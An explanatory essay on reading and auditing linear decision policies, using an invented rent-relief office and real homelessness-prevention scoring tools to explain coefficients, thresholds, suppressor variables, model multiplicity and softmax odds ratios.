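# Reading and auditing linear decision policies through their coefficients

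## What a linear decision policy is

A linear decision policy is a rule that multiplies each recorded fact about a case by a fixed number, adds the results into a score, and turns the score into a decision. The sociologist Ernest Burgess proposed one for parole in 1928, and several homelessness-prevention programs in California use one today to select applicants. Anyone who has the numbers can redo the arithmetic by hand. Whether an outsider can also use an agency's published numbers to check that its policy is accurate, lawful and fair depends on assumptions about the rule, the people who read it, and what an audit needs.

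### Features, weights and scores

Take an invented office that helps tenants who have fallen behind on their rent. For each applicant a clerk records the months of arrears ($x_1$), whether the landlord has served an eviction notice ($x_2$, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no) and the number of documents missing from the file ($x_3$). Each of these is a feature: one input to the policy, in the form in which the office codes it. The office can pay now, ask for documents, or refer the tenant to a caseworker, and it computes a score for each action:

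- pay now: $0.5x_1 + 1.0x_2 - 1.5x_3$
- ask for documents: $0.5 + 0.2x_1 + 0.5x_3$
- refer to a caseworker: $-1.0 + 0.6x_1 + 1.5x_2$

A number that multiplies a feature is a coefficient, or weight. The number standing alone is the intercept, which is the score when every feature is zero. Paying now has an intercept of 0. Where a feature is missing from a formula its coefficient is zero, so an eviction notice does nothing to the score for requesting documents. A second rule sets the size of the grant in dollars, with a floor of 0 and a cap of 600:

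- grant: $100 + 200x_1 + 150x_2 - 100x_3$

Suppose a tenant is two months behind, has an eviction notice and has left out one document, so the features are (2, 1, 1). Paying now scores 1.0 + 1.0 − 1.5 = 0.5. Asking for documents scores 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.5 = 1.4, and a referral scores −1.0 + 1.2 + 1.5 = 1.7. The grant formula gives 100 + 400 + 150 − 100 = 550.

The office still needs an output function, a fixed rule for turning these four numbers into an action or an amount. It could take the action with the highest score, which here is a referral. It could instead use softmax to turn the three action scores into probabilities, then draw an action at random with those probabilities. For the grant, the output function is clipping, which raises any result below the floor to the floor and lowers any result above the cap to the cap. The policy is the whole mapping from features to decision, including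 the output function.

Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Policy Learning with Weight Clipping and Heaviside Composite Optimization*, write the highest-score version compactly as

$$g(x) = \arg\max_j \; (x^\top \beta^j + b_j)$$

where $x$ is the list of features, $\beta^j$ is the list of coefficients for action $j$, and $b_j$ is the intercept, which they call the "base score".

Real forms have the same structure. On Santa Clara County's *Homelessness Prevention Assessment Tool (HPAT)*, every household starts with 2.7 points. A debt to a person or company adds 2.8, and violence or threats in the past year add 2.5. Two items are counts, with each emergency-room visit in the past six months adding 0.5 and each spell of homelessness in the past three years adding 0.9. A household with a debt, two emergency-room visits and one earlier spell of homelessness scores 2.7 + 2.8 + 1.0 + 0.9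 = 7.4. The 2.7-point intercept doesn't affect how households rank, because they all get it. It matters only when scores are compared with a cut-off, and the form doesn't include one.

The coding of the features deserves as much attention as the weights. The county gives a household 2.0 points for answering yes to either or both of two health questions, one about disabilities and chronic conditions that make it hard to stay housed or to work, and the other about chronic conditions without appropriate care. The feature is therefore "yes to at least one of these", and the rule is linear in the coded features but not in the raw answers. The county also asks about notices from a landlord or the court but lists no points beside that question, whereas the invented office gives an eviction notice a good deal of weight.

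### From a prediction to a policy

Many scores start as predictions, and people can easily start using them as policies without noticing the change. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two. A prediction model estimates $R(X)$, the probability of some outcome for a person with features $X$. A decision policy $\pi(X)$ assigns that person one of the actions available to the institution. For example, an estimate that a family has a 30 percent chance of losing its home doesn't determine whether the institution helps. The estimate becomes a policy when the institution sets a threshold $t$ and a rule to help whenever $R(X) > t$.

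Liu, Raji and colleagues describe two common ways to set the threshold. One is to let the budget decide, so that the institution helps the highest-risk people until the money runs out. The other is to compare how bad the two possible errors are. Suppose that failing to help a family which then loses its home is four times as bad as paying a family that would have kept it anyway. The expected harm is then $4R$ from doing nothing and $1 - R$ from paying, so the office should pay when $4R > 1 - R$, that is, when the risk exceeds 20 percent. The model estimates $R$, but it can't determine whether the ratio should be four, two or ten.

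A single score can also have several thresholds. Under the King County Regional Homelessness Authority's *Homelessness Prevention Vulnerability Tool* (2023) in Washington State, a household with 0 to 14 points can get housing stabilization services but no financial assistance, and one with 15 to 20 points can get both. Moving from 10 points to 14 therefore doesn't change what a household can get, but one more point makes it eligible for financial assistance.

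The choice of threshold can affect many decisions. *Serving Highest Needs* (Klingmann and Gross, 2026) covers about 55,000 applications to six prevention programs in the San Francisco Bay Area. Applicants fill in an online screener of 14 to 20 items that gives points for circumstances such as living without a lease, and those who reach a threshold set by their program get priority. Each program can move its threshold as funding changes. San Francisco raised its threshold from 8 to 10 in September 2023, and the share of applicants with priority fell from 73 percent in the two months before to 60 percent after. If the points for each item stayed the same, a tenant with a score of 9 and no recent homelessness would have had priority in August but not in October with the same answers.

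The qualification about recent homelessness is needed because the programs give priority to anyone who reports homelessness in the last two years, regardless of score. The sum could include this exception if recent homelessness were worth as many points as the threshold and no other item subtracted points. Because the exception is separate from the sum, a reader with only the points and the threshold would misclassify some applicants. Klingmann and Gross found that 84 percent of the 21 percent of applicants who qualified under the exception had enough points anyway, so about 3 percent of all applicants got priority only because of the exception.

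Priority also doesn't guarantee payment, because caseworkers still have to reach the household, confirm that it is eligible and settle the amount case by case. By March 2026, 54 percent of the applications with priority had led to financial assistance. Another 5,941 applicants received money with scores below the threshold. Most of them were in San Francisco before 2023, which Klingmann and Gross think likely reflects the response to the pandemic. Whether a formula fixes "the decision" therefore depends on what "the decision" refers to, such as giving priority or making a payment.

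Accurate predictions can still lead to a harmful policy. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to cut back on palliative radiotherapy for patients with end-stage cancer. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from the speed of tumor growth, and reserves the therapy for patients with slow-growing tumors, who are predicted to live longer. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so the new policy withdraws treatment from the patients who would have benefited from it. They die sooner, which widens the survival gap between the two groups. The model then separates short from long survivors at least as well as before, so the policy would look successful to anyone monitoring the model's predictive performance.

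The underlying confusion is between who is at risk and who would benefit from help. A policy can target either group, and Liu, Raji and colleagues point out that the best choices for one aim may not be the best for the other. In Santa Clara County, there is some evidence that the help works. Results for America's *Homelessness prevention system*, a profile of the county's program, cites a 2023 randomized trial in which people who received financial assistance on top of other services became homeless at a rate 3.8 percentage points lower than people who received only the other services. But the trial tested financial assistance, and it does not establish that 2.8 points is the right weight for a debt.

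Even where prediction is the right basis for action, one cannot evaluate the model and the threshold separately. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025) finds, using algebra and simulations, that decisions can suffer when a planner departs from the best pair of prediction model and threshold, whether in the model or in the threshold.

Some policies contain no prediction. In *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, Recht (2025) follows the psychologist Paul Meehl in calling any step-by-step procedure from data to decision a mechanical rule. A mechanical rule is "actuarial" only if it rests on rates of past occurrences. A hard income threshold for a tax credit is mechanical but not actuarial, because it reflects what the legislature wants and forecasts nothing. The invented rent office's policy also forecasts nothing. Its 1.7 for a referral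 is not a probability, and the office only compares it with 1.4 and 0.5.

### Where the weights come from

Analysts can fit weights to past outcomes. In *Simple rules to guide expert classifications*, Jung, Concannon and colleagues (2020) did this for judges' decisions on whether to release defendants before trial, running a regression on old cases and rounding the coefficients to small whole numbers. Engineers can train weights by trial and error in a simulator. In *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) taught simulated robots to walk by nudging all the weights in random directions, comparing the rewards, and shifting the weights toward the directions that earned more. People can also set weights by hand, as Burgess did when he scored 21 facts about each Illinois prisoner as 0 or 1 and added them up.

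Burgess's equal weights predicted reoffending fairly well. According to Recht, only one of the 68 men with at least 16 favorable factors committed another crime, while 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five did. You usually can't tell from a weight how it was chosen, because a regression and a committee could both produce a 0.5. The Santa Clara form credits other assessment tools and feedback from participants and service providers for its content, but it doesn't explain how any particular number on it was derived.

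### Understanding a rule, checking it, and answering for it

People who praise simple rules tend to conflate three properties. A policy is interpretable if a person can understand how it turns features into decisions. It is auditable if an outsider can check it against a standard. It is governed if some person or body is accountable for what it contains and has the authority to change it.

Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, define an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, typically against existing standards. The conditions they list for an audit include documentation, traceable data and access to logs. In their view, a system can be auditable without being transparent or explainable, although both help. One of their examples is an investigation by the news organization ProPublica of COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of reoffending.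 The journalists did not have the formula, but they compared scores with what defendants went on to do and reported bias against defendants of color.

Conversely, a reader can understand every weight on the Santa Clara form and still be unable to check from it whether the county was right to turn a particular household away, because that depends on a cut-off the form doesn't include.

*A Framework for Responsible AI Systems* (2025) treats auditability as necessary but not sufficient for responsible use. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) describes how responsibility is spread across developers, data providers, deploying organizations, field users and regulators, with gaps between them. The Bay Area screener is an example. All Home, a nonprofit, convened the working group that developed the model and the assessment tool. Bay Area Community Services, a service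 provider, built the application platform with All Home. Local programs vary the questions and points and set the thresholds, and caseworkers decide the amounts. An applicant who thinks that living without a lease deserves more points might not know which of these groups to contact.

### The claim in three premises

Researchers who recommend linear rules often do so for their legibility. Liu, Qin and colleagues write that the coefficients measure how important a given feature is for a given action, and that the resulting rule is interpretable. Jung and colleagues call their rules "clear" in that they expose the grounds of a classification, and add that clarity can become a legal requirement when society demands to know how algorithms reach decisions. Neither group says that publishing coefficients is enough for an audit. That is a stronger claim, and to get to it one needs something like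 the following:

1. The weights, together with the feature definitions and the output function, fix every decision.
2. A competent reader can work out from them what the policy does.
3. What a reviewer must judge (error, unlawful treatment, unfair effect) can be judged from that.

If all three premises hold, publishing a linear policy opens it to audit. Each premise could fail for different reasons and would need a different remedy. If the published rule does not determine the decisions, perhaps because of an unlisted exception or a caseworker's discretion, the agency has published too little and could publish more. If the rule is complete but readers cannot work out what it does, they need training, software or a better presentation. A failure of the last premise would be harder to fix, because a reviewer who had the entire rule and understood it perfectly would still need outside evidence,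 such as records of who applied and what happened to them.

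## What a single coefficient does and does not say

The invented rent office adds 0.6 to a tenant's referral score for each month of arrears. Someone who comes across that 0.6 could take it to mean any of three things:

- The rule reading: if the clerk enters one more month of arrears and changes nothing else, the score rises by 0.6.
- The data reading: in the past cases that analysts used to fit the weights, an extra month of arrears went with an outcome 0.6 higher on the score's scale, among tenants who were alike on the other features.
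- The causal reading: if a tenant fell another month behind, the outcome itself would change by that much.

The rule reading is true by construction. In a weighted sum, raising one feature by one unit and holding the rest fixed changes the total by exactly that feature's coefficient, for any tenant and any source of weights. This holds for the score but not always for the decision, because softmax or clipping is then applied to the score. The next section covers the odds ratios that people quote for probabilities. The data reading applies only if someone fitted the weights to data. If a committee chose the 0.6, there is no fitting data for it to describe. The causal reading needs separate evidence, such as an experiment.

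A medical example shows that one reading of a coefficient can be true while another is unsupported. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes a model that predicted death from pneumonia and assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. If the model were a weighted sum with a coefficient of −0.4 for asthma, the rule reading would be that ticking the asthma box lowers the score by 0.4, which is true however patients are treated. The data reading would be that patients with asthma died less often than otherwise similar patients. This was true of the hospital's records because doctors had treated the patients with asthma more aggressively. If the hospital used the model for triage, these patients would get less aggressive treatment and the association could disappear. The causal reading would be that asthma protects people from dying of pneumonia, which the records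 don't support, but an auditor who checked only that the software subtracts 0.4 would not find this problem.

### Units, reference categories and the intercept

Even the rule reading requires some care, because a coefficient is an amount per unit. If the rent office recorded arrears in years instead of months, the 0.6 would become 7.2 and every tenant would keep the same score. *Visual Knowledge Discovery with General Line Coordinates* (2023) lists the usual reasons people give for calling linear models interpretable, including that features with larger weights have more effect. In the referral score, an eviction notice has a weight of 1.5, so it looks more important than arrears in months but much less important than arrears in years. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) accepts comparing weights by size only on the assumption that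 the features are already on a common scale.

The usual common scale is the standard deviation, which measures how much a feature varies across people. Multiplying each coefficient by its feature's standard deviation gives a standardized coefficient. Suppose arrears have a standard deviation of 2 months and one tenant in five has an eviction notice, so that this yes/no feature has a standard deviation of 0.4. The standardized coefficients are then 1.2 for arrears and 0.6 for the notice. In another district, where arrears have a standard deviation of half a month and half the tenants have a notice, they are 0.3 and 0.75. The order has reversed although the rule is the same. A standardized coefficient depends on both the rule and the population, so an agency that publishes one has to name the population.

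Categories bring in a different kind of arbitrariness. Suppose a form distinguishes tenants with a lease, tenants without one and people staying with friends. The analyst normally codes two of these as yes/no features and leaves the other out as the reference category, whose score is the intercept. The two versions below are the same rule:

| | Reference: has a lease | Reference: staying with friends |
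|---|---|---|
| Intercept | −1.0 | 0.6 |
| Has a lease | (reference) | −1.6 |
| No lease | +1.0 | −0.6 |
| Staying with friends | +1.6 | (reference) |

In both versions, a person with a lease scores −1.0, a person without one scores 0, and a person staying with friends scores 0.6. But the coefficient for having no lease is positive in one version and negative in the other, because it measures the difference from whichever group the analyst left out. The coefficient for women in the Austrian job-seeker score likewise measures the difference from men.

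The intercept depends on where each feature's zero is set. If a score includes a person's age in years, the intercept is the score for someone aged zero whose other features are also zero, although the agency will never score anyone that age. Measuring age in years above 40 instead would change the intercept but not the coefficient for age.

### Contributions and their baselines

People who receive a decision usually want to know how much each fact counted in their own case, but a coefficient can show this only relative to a baseline. The tenant in the earlier example is two months behind, has an eviction notice, and has a referral score of 1.7. Measured from zero, the arrears contribute 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 and the notice contributes 1.5, on top of an intercept of −1.0. The office could instead measure from its average applicant, who is three months behind, has a 20 percent chance of having a notice,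 and scores −1.0 + 1.8 + 0.3 = 1.1. The tenant's arrears then contribute 0.6 × (2 − 3) = −0.6 and the notice contributes 1.5 × (1 − 0.2) = 1.2, which added to 1.1 again gives 1.7. Depending on the baseline, the office could truthfully tell the tenant that the arrears raised the score or that they lowered it.

A popular method for computing such contributions is the Shapley value, which comes from the theory of how to divide a payoff among the members of a team. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) proves that for a linear model with independent features it reduces to

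$$\phi_j = \beta_j\,(x_j^* - E[x_j])$$

where $x_j^*$ is the person's own value and $E[x_j]$ is the average. This is the calculation in the last paragraph with the average applicant as the baseline.

When features are correlated, the method has two versions, which can disagree about whether a feature contributed at all. Suppose a score depends only on arrears, with weight 1, and the file also records the number of reminder letters, which has weight 0. Both features have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The conditional version measures how much our best guess of the score changes as we learn each feature, averaged over the possible orders of learning them. If a tenant is 1 standard deviation above average in letters, someone who learns this first will raise their guess from 0 to 0.8, because many letters suggest high arrears. Someone who already knows the arrears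 learns nothing more about the score from the letters. The average of these two changes is 0.4, so the letters get a contribution of 0.4 even though the rule ignores them.

The marginal version fills in the unknown features from the whole population regardless of the known ones, so it gives the letters zero. It therefore evaluates the rule on combinations that rarely occur, such as a tenant with many letters and no arrears. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) recommends the marginal version for explaining a model and the conditional one for exploring relationships in the data. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) makes the same distinction, and found that the conditional version recovered more of the truly relevant features when a sparse linear model was fitted to gene-expression data. An applicant who wants to know what the office's formula did needs the marginal version,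 because changing the number of letters alone would not change the decision.

### A large weight on an uninformative feature

The data reading includes the words "among tenants who were alike on the other features", and readers who drop them can go badly wrong. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, were writing for brain researchers, some of whom took large weights as a sign of where in the brain a process occurs. Their simplest example has two sensors. One picks up the signal of interest $s$ plus a disturbance $d$, such as the heartbeat, and the other picks up only the disturbance:

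$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d$$

The best weights are (1, −1), because $x_1 - x_2 = s$. If the signal is 1 and the heartbeat is 5, the sensors read 6 and 5, and the score is 1. If the heartbeat is −3 instead, they read −2 and −3, and the score is still 1. The two weights are equal in magnitude, yet someone with only $x_2$ could do no better than guess. Statisticians call a feature like $x_2$ a suppressor.

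The suppressor can even get the larger weight. In a second example from Haufe and colleagues, one channel alone has a correlation of 0.83 with the true class and the other has 0.04. The best linear combination reaches 0.92, and it gives the nearly useless channel twice the weight of the useful one. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derive the general formula for this kind of problem. For every unit of weight on the informative feature, the suppressor gets

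$$-c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}$$

where $c$ is the correlation between the noise in the two features and $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the standard deviations of that noise. The ratio can be as large as one likes. Part of that is only a matter of units, though, since $s_1/s_2$ changes whenever someone rescales a feature. In the example with weights of 1 and 2, standardizing both coefficients brings the suppressor down from twice the other weight to a little under half of it. That is still far from zero.

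The three readings give different answers for the two sensors. If a technician types in a value of $x_2$ one unit higher, the score falls by 1. In the data, $x_2$ has no association with the signal overall, but among recordings with the same $x_1$, a higher $x_2$ goes with a lower signal, and the weight captures this relationship. If the patient's heartbeat changes, both sensors move together, so neither the signal nor the score changes. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) makes this last point about a nearly identical example. Changing one feature while holding the others fixed may be impossible in the world, even though it is easy on a form.

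Suppressors matter to an auditor because a protected attribute can be one. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) gives the case of a disease marker whose normal level differs between men and women. If the marker runs 2 points higher in healthy men, a good linear model would subtract 2 points for being male. Without that coefficient, every healthy man would look 2 points sicker than an equally healthy woman, but an auditor who saw −2 beside "male" might think the model was biased. Haufe and colleagues apply the same reasoning to hiring, where a weight on a protected attribute could mean that the model exploits the attribute or that it removes the attribute's influence from another feature. The auditor can't tell which from the coefficient alone, and a weight that removes this influence isn't necessarily lawful or harmless.

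There is a remedy for linear models, and it requires data. Haufe and colleagues replace the weights by what they call an activation pattern, which for a single score is proportional to

$$\Sigma_x w = \mathrm{Cov}(x, \hat{s})$$

Here $w$ is the list of weights, $\Sigma_x$ holds the variances and covariances of the features, and $\hat{s}$ is the score. The formula computes how each feature varies together with the score. For the two sensors, the score equals the signal, which is unrelated to the heartbeat, so the pattern gives $x_2$ a value of zero. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends the idea to more complex models by fitting a linear approximation around one case and converting its weights. On test images with known answers, this method highlighted fewer irrelevant features than the alternatives did.

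The pattern helps with the data reading but would mislead anyone who used it for the rule reading. The reminder letters have a weight of zero, yet they would get a high value in the pattern because they vary with the arrears and hence with the score. An auditor therefore needs both the weights and the covariances, and agencies that publish a formula usually publish only the weights. It is less clear how often the problem is serious. Haufe and colleagues write that suppressors occur widely in real data, but these examples were built to contain one, so they show only that the problem can occur.

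### Two features that always agree

Suppose the rent office records arrears as reported by both the tenant and the landlord, and the two figures matched in every past case. Each past applicant then gets the same score under any pair of weights on these figures that adds up to 0.6. The table compares a past case with a new one in which the figures differ.

| Weight on tenant's figure | Weight on landlord's figure | Both report 2 months | Tenant reports 3, landlord reports 1 |
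|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 0 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 1.8 | −1.2 | 1.2 | 4.2 |

The four rules are different, and the rule reading correctly distinguishes them. No amount of past data could show which one is right, because the data contain no case in which one figure changed and the other did not. The fitting method determines the choice. Ridge regression, a common method, penalizes the sum of the squared weights, which favors the even split of 0.3 and 0.3. Another analyst might delete one column, which amounts to choosing 0.6 and 0. When the features agree nearly always, a fit does produce a single answer, but a slightly different sample could shift much of the weight from one feature to the other.

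Measures of importance don't solve this problem. LOCO (leave one covariate out), for example, refits the model without a feature and records how much accuracy falls. Here it would give zero for both the tenant's figure and the landlord's, although together they contain everything the office knows about arrears. *Feature Importance* (2023) defends the zeros as correct, since one can drop either feature without losing accuracy, and doubts that Shapley values solve the problem by dividing the credit between the two. An auditor therefore can't conclude from a zero coefficient that a policy doesn't use the information in that feature, because a duplicate feature may supply it.

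### Lipton's objection and the reply to it

For reasons like these, Lipton disputes the common claim that linear models are more interpretable than deep neural networks. He separates three kinds of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can step through the whole calculation in reasonable time, and decomposable if each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, for example whether it provably arrives at a single solution. Lipton grants that linear models have more algorithmic transparency, but a linear model with thousands of features is not simulatable, and one with elaborately constructed features is not decomposable. He adds that linear models often need such features to match the accuracy of neural networks, which can work from nearly raw data.

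Lipton also warns that weights are fragile, using the association between vaccination and flu risk as an example. Invented numbers show how the sign can flip. Suppose the risk is 5 percent for young unvaccinated people, old age adds 10 percentage points, and vaccination subtracts 3. Suppose also that 80 percent of vaccinated people are old, compared with 20 percent of unvaccinated people. The average risk is then 10 percent among the vaccinated and 7 percent among the unvaccinated. Both a model that leaves out age and one that includes it summarize these data correctly, but the first gives vaccination a coefficient of +3 points and the second gives it −3.

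One can reply that the flu example challenges the data and causal readings but not the rule reading. If an agency used the version without age, entering "vaccinated" would raise a person's score by 3 points, and an auditor would find that useful to know, however misleading the number is about vaccines. *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022) supports this division by distinguishing auditing a model from using it to learn about the world. It notes that auditors may care about properties that correspond to nothing in the world, such as how the model behaves on unrealistic combinations of features. Even *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability*, which calls the label "intrinsically interpretable" inaccurate and often misleading, accepts that the weights fully describe a linear model.

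The reply seems right about fragile signs but weaker against the rest of Lipton's case. With thousands of features, the rule reading of each weight is still exact, but nobody can hold the whole rule in mind. Constructed features cause a subtler problem, because their coefficients can describe changes that cannot occur. If a score includes both age and age squared, no one can change age and hold age squared fixed, even on the form. An auditor has to combine the two terms to find how a one-year increase in age changes the score. This is possible with a short formula and a clear list of definitions, so the rule reading depends on the documentation as well as the weights.

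### Many good models with different weights

Many prediction problems have a large number of about equally accurate models with different coefficients, and duplicate features are an extreme case of this. The statistician Leo Breiman named the phenomenon the Rashomon effect in 2001, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. If one model gives most weight to debt and an equally accurate one gives most weight to past homelessness, neither set of weights is good evidence about what drives homelessness. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) addresses this problem by studying how important a variable is across an entire class of prediction models at once.

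The competing models may also give the same person different predictions. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun, 2019) illustrates this with 100 cases, 25 for each combination of two yes/no features. The outcome is positive when exactly one feature is present and negative otherwise. No linear rule can get all four combinations right, but four different linear rules each get three right and make 25 errors. Any two of these rules give different predictions in 50 cases. Whichever rule is chosen, each of the 100 people would get a different prediction from at least one of the other three.

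Marx and colleagues define two measures for real data. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that could change if the agency swapped its model for one competing model. Ambiguity is the share of people whose prediction would change under at least one competitor. On the COMPAS data that ProPublica collected, a competing model only 1 percent less accurate than the best one gave conflicting predictions for over 17 percent of people, and 44 percent would have received a different prediction under at least one competitor. These figures depend on how much accuracy one is willing to give up. There is no natural value for that, and *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) leaves the choice to the application.

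Classifiers that make the same yes-or-no predictions can also differ in the risks they assign. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) constructs two classifiers that classify every case the same way, but one puts a particular person's risk at 9.3 percent and the other at 40.0 percent. This difference would matter in any program that ranks people by risk or changes its threshold, as the Bay Area programs do.

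More recent work is less alarming. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) argues that noise in the world is why many different models can be good, and that when there are many good models, some are likely to be simple. On this view, an agency facing a noisy problem can often use a short linear rule with little loss of accuracy. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) tested how much similarly accurate models disagree, using about 17,500 releases from prisons in Catalonia, where staff have used the risk tool RisCanvi since 2009. They searched for linear scoring rules with whole-number weights that were about as accurate as the best one and had small differences in error rates between groups. The rules had different coefficients but agreed on individual prisoners much more than they would in the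 theoretical worst case.

This doesn't contradict the 44 percent. A person counts toward ambiguity if even one competing model in the set gives a different answer, whereas Singh and Castillo measure how often two models from a finite set give the same answer. They also imposed constraints that narrow the set. One constraint fixes the signs of coefficients so that progress in rehabilitation can only lower a prisoner's score. Prison staff expect a tool to work that way, and the requirement is sensible. But it makes the sign of such a coefficient a design decision, so the sign is not evidence that education or treatment reduces reoffending.

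For the disagreements that remain, Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest risk that any of the models assigns. A prisoner then counts as a likely reoffender only if all the models agree. This removes one source of arbitrariness, but the lowest of several weighted sums is not itself a weighted sum, so an agency could not describe the policy by publishing a single list of coefficients. The effect of one more year of schooling on a prisoner's score would depend on which model gave that prisoner the lowest score.

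## Choosing among actions: linear scores with softmax

A feature can raise an action's score and still make that action less likely, because the feature may raise the other scores by more. This happens under softmax, which gives action $j$, with the score $s_j$, the probability

$$p_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

where the sum runs over all the actions. The exponential makes every term positive, and dividing by the total makes the probabilities add up to one. The rent office's tenant, with features (2, 1, 1), scores 0.5 for paying now, 1.4 for asking for documents and 1.7 for a referral. The exponentials are 1.65, 4.06 and 5.47, and their total is 11.18. The probabilities are therefore about 0.15, 0.36 and 0.49.

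### Log-odds and odds ratios

All the actions have the same denominator, so it cancels when we divide one probability by another:

$$\frac{p_j}{p_k} = e^{s_j - s_k}$$

This ratio is the odds of action $j$ against action $k$. Write $w_{ji}$ for the weight of feature $i$ in the score for action $j$, and $b_j$ for that action's intercept. Taking logarithms gives

$$\log\frac{p_j}{p_k} = (b_j - b_k) + \sum_i (w_{ji} - w_{ki})\,x_i$$

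The log-odds are linear in the features, and the slope for each feature is the difference between its two coefficients. Arrears have a weight of 0.6 for a referral and 0.2 for a request for documents, so each extra month adds 0.4 to the log-odds of a referral against a request. That multiplies the odds by $e^{0.4}$, or about 1.49. Our tenant's odds are 1.35 to 1, and with another month of arrears they would be 2.01 to 1. This multiplier, called an odds ratio, is the same for every tenant.

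When there are only two actions, softmax reduces to logistic regression, the standard method for yes-or-no outcomes. Suppose the office could only pay or refer. Subtracting the payment score from the referral score gives

$$d = -1.0 + 0.1x_1 + 0.5x_2 + 1.5x_3, \qquad p_{\text{refer}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}$$

Each missing document lowers the payment score by 1.5, which adds 1.5 to the log-odds of a referral and multiplies the odds by about 4.5. The referral formula has no term for missing documents, so someone who read only that formula could miss this effect.

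Each missing document multiplies the odds of a referral by 4.5, but it would be wrong to tell tenants that it makes a referral 4.5 times as likely. In this two-action version, a tenant who is two months behind with an eviction notice and a complete file has a 43 percent chance of a referral. One missing document raises this to 77 percent, 1.8 times as high, and a second raises it to 94 percent, 1.2 times as high again. An odds ratio is close to the ratio of probabilities only when the action is rare both before and after the change.

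### Only differences between actions matter

Since the log-odds depend on differences, an office can change every coefficient in its published table without changing a single decision. Here are three versions of the arrears weights:

| Arrears weight | Pay now | Ask for documents | Refer |
|---|---|---|---|
| As adopted | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| After subtracting 0.6 from each | −0.1 | −0.4 | 0 |
| After subtracting their average | 0.07 | −0.23 | 0.17 |

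For a tenant who is two months behind, the second version lowers all three scores by 1.2. This multiplies every exponential by $e^{-1.2}$, which cancels between the numerator and the denominator, so the probabilities stay the same. They also stay the same if we add any list of numbers $v$ to the weights of every action, because each score then changes by the same amount, $v^\top x$, or if we add one constant to every intercept. The policy therefore depends on only 8 differences among the 12 numbers the office publishes.

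The signs of the weights in either row don't show whether arrears count in favor of every action or none, because only the differences between the actions' weights affect the probabilities. For the same reason, the policy ignores a feature when its weight is the same for every action, whether that weight is 0 or 40. A zero for one action doesn't show that the policy ignores the feature.

Statisticians handle this limit by convention. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) sets all the coefficients of one reference action to zero and interprets the others as log odds ratios against it. Economists reach the same limit from a theory in which a person picks the alternative with the highest utility and an analyst observes only part of that utility. *Fast Estimation of Multinomial Logit Models* (2014) notes that these models cannot determine absolute utility.

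Published tables don't always follow the convention. *ReShap* (2026) gives a linear score for each action of a simulated lunar lander, as a readable approximation of a policy learned by trial and error. In one table, the lander's height has a coefficient of 2.71 for one action and 0.443 for another. Both coefficients are positive, but greater height makes the second action less likely relative to the first. Each additional unit of height multiplies the odds of the first action over the second by $e^{2.27}$, or nearly 10.

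The invariance doesn't affect interpretations that compare the weights of different actions, because adding the same numbers to every action's weights leaves the differences between them unchanged. For example, Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025), in *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, fitted a softmax policy to imitate a trading program that could buy an asset, sell it short (a bet that its price will fall) or do nothing. The two most influential features were the amounts that other traders were offering to buy and to sell at the best prices. Their weights for buying and for selling short were similar in size but opposite in sign. The researchers therefore concluded that the program buys when there is more demand than supply and sells short when there is less.

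### Temperature, random draws and repeating a decision

Designers often divide the scores by a number called the temperature, $\tau$, before applying softmax:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{s_j/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{s_k/\tau}}$$

The calculation above used a temperature of 1. At 0.5, our tenant's probabilities become 0.06, 0.33 and 0.61, and at 0.1, the probability of a referral is 0.95. At 10, the three probabilities are 0.31, 0.34 and 0.35, so the scores hardly matter. Some texts multiply the scores by a constant instead, as TU Berlin's *Discussion of modeling assumptions* does in its notes on travel choices. A large multiplier has the same effect as a low temperature.

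Temperature changes the odds ratios too. An extra month of arrears multiplies the odds of a referral over a request for documents by 1.49 at a temperature of 1 and by 2.23 at a temperature of 0.5. If an office publishes its weights but not its temperature, an outsider can rank the actions for each tenant but can't compute the probabilities. This is one way the first premise can fail, and the office can easily fix it by publishing the temperature.

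If the office draws actions at random using the softmax probabilities, about 15 of every 100 tenants with our tenant's features will get money, 36 a request for documents and 49 a referral. If it takes the highest-scoring action, all 100 will get a referral. The choice between these rules also changes how a coefficient affects decisions. If our tenant were one month behind instead of two, a request for documents would score 1.2 and a referral 1.1. An office that takes the highest score would therefore switch from a request to a referral when the second month is recorded, and a third month would not change the action. Under random draws, every extra month shifts the probabilities a little.

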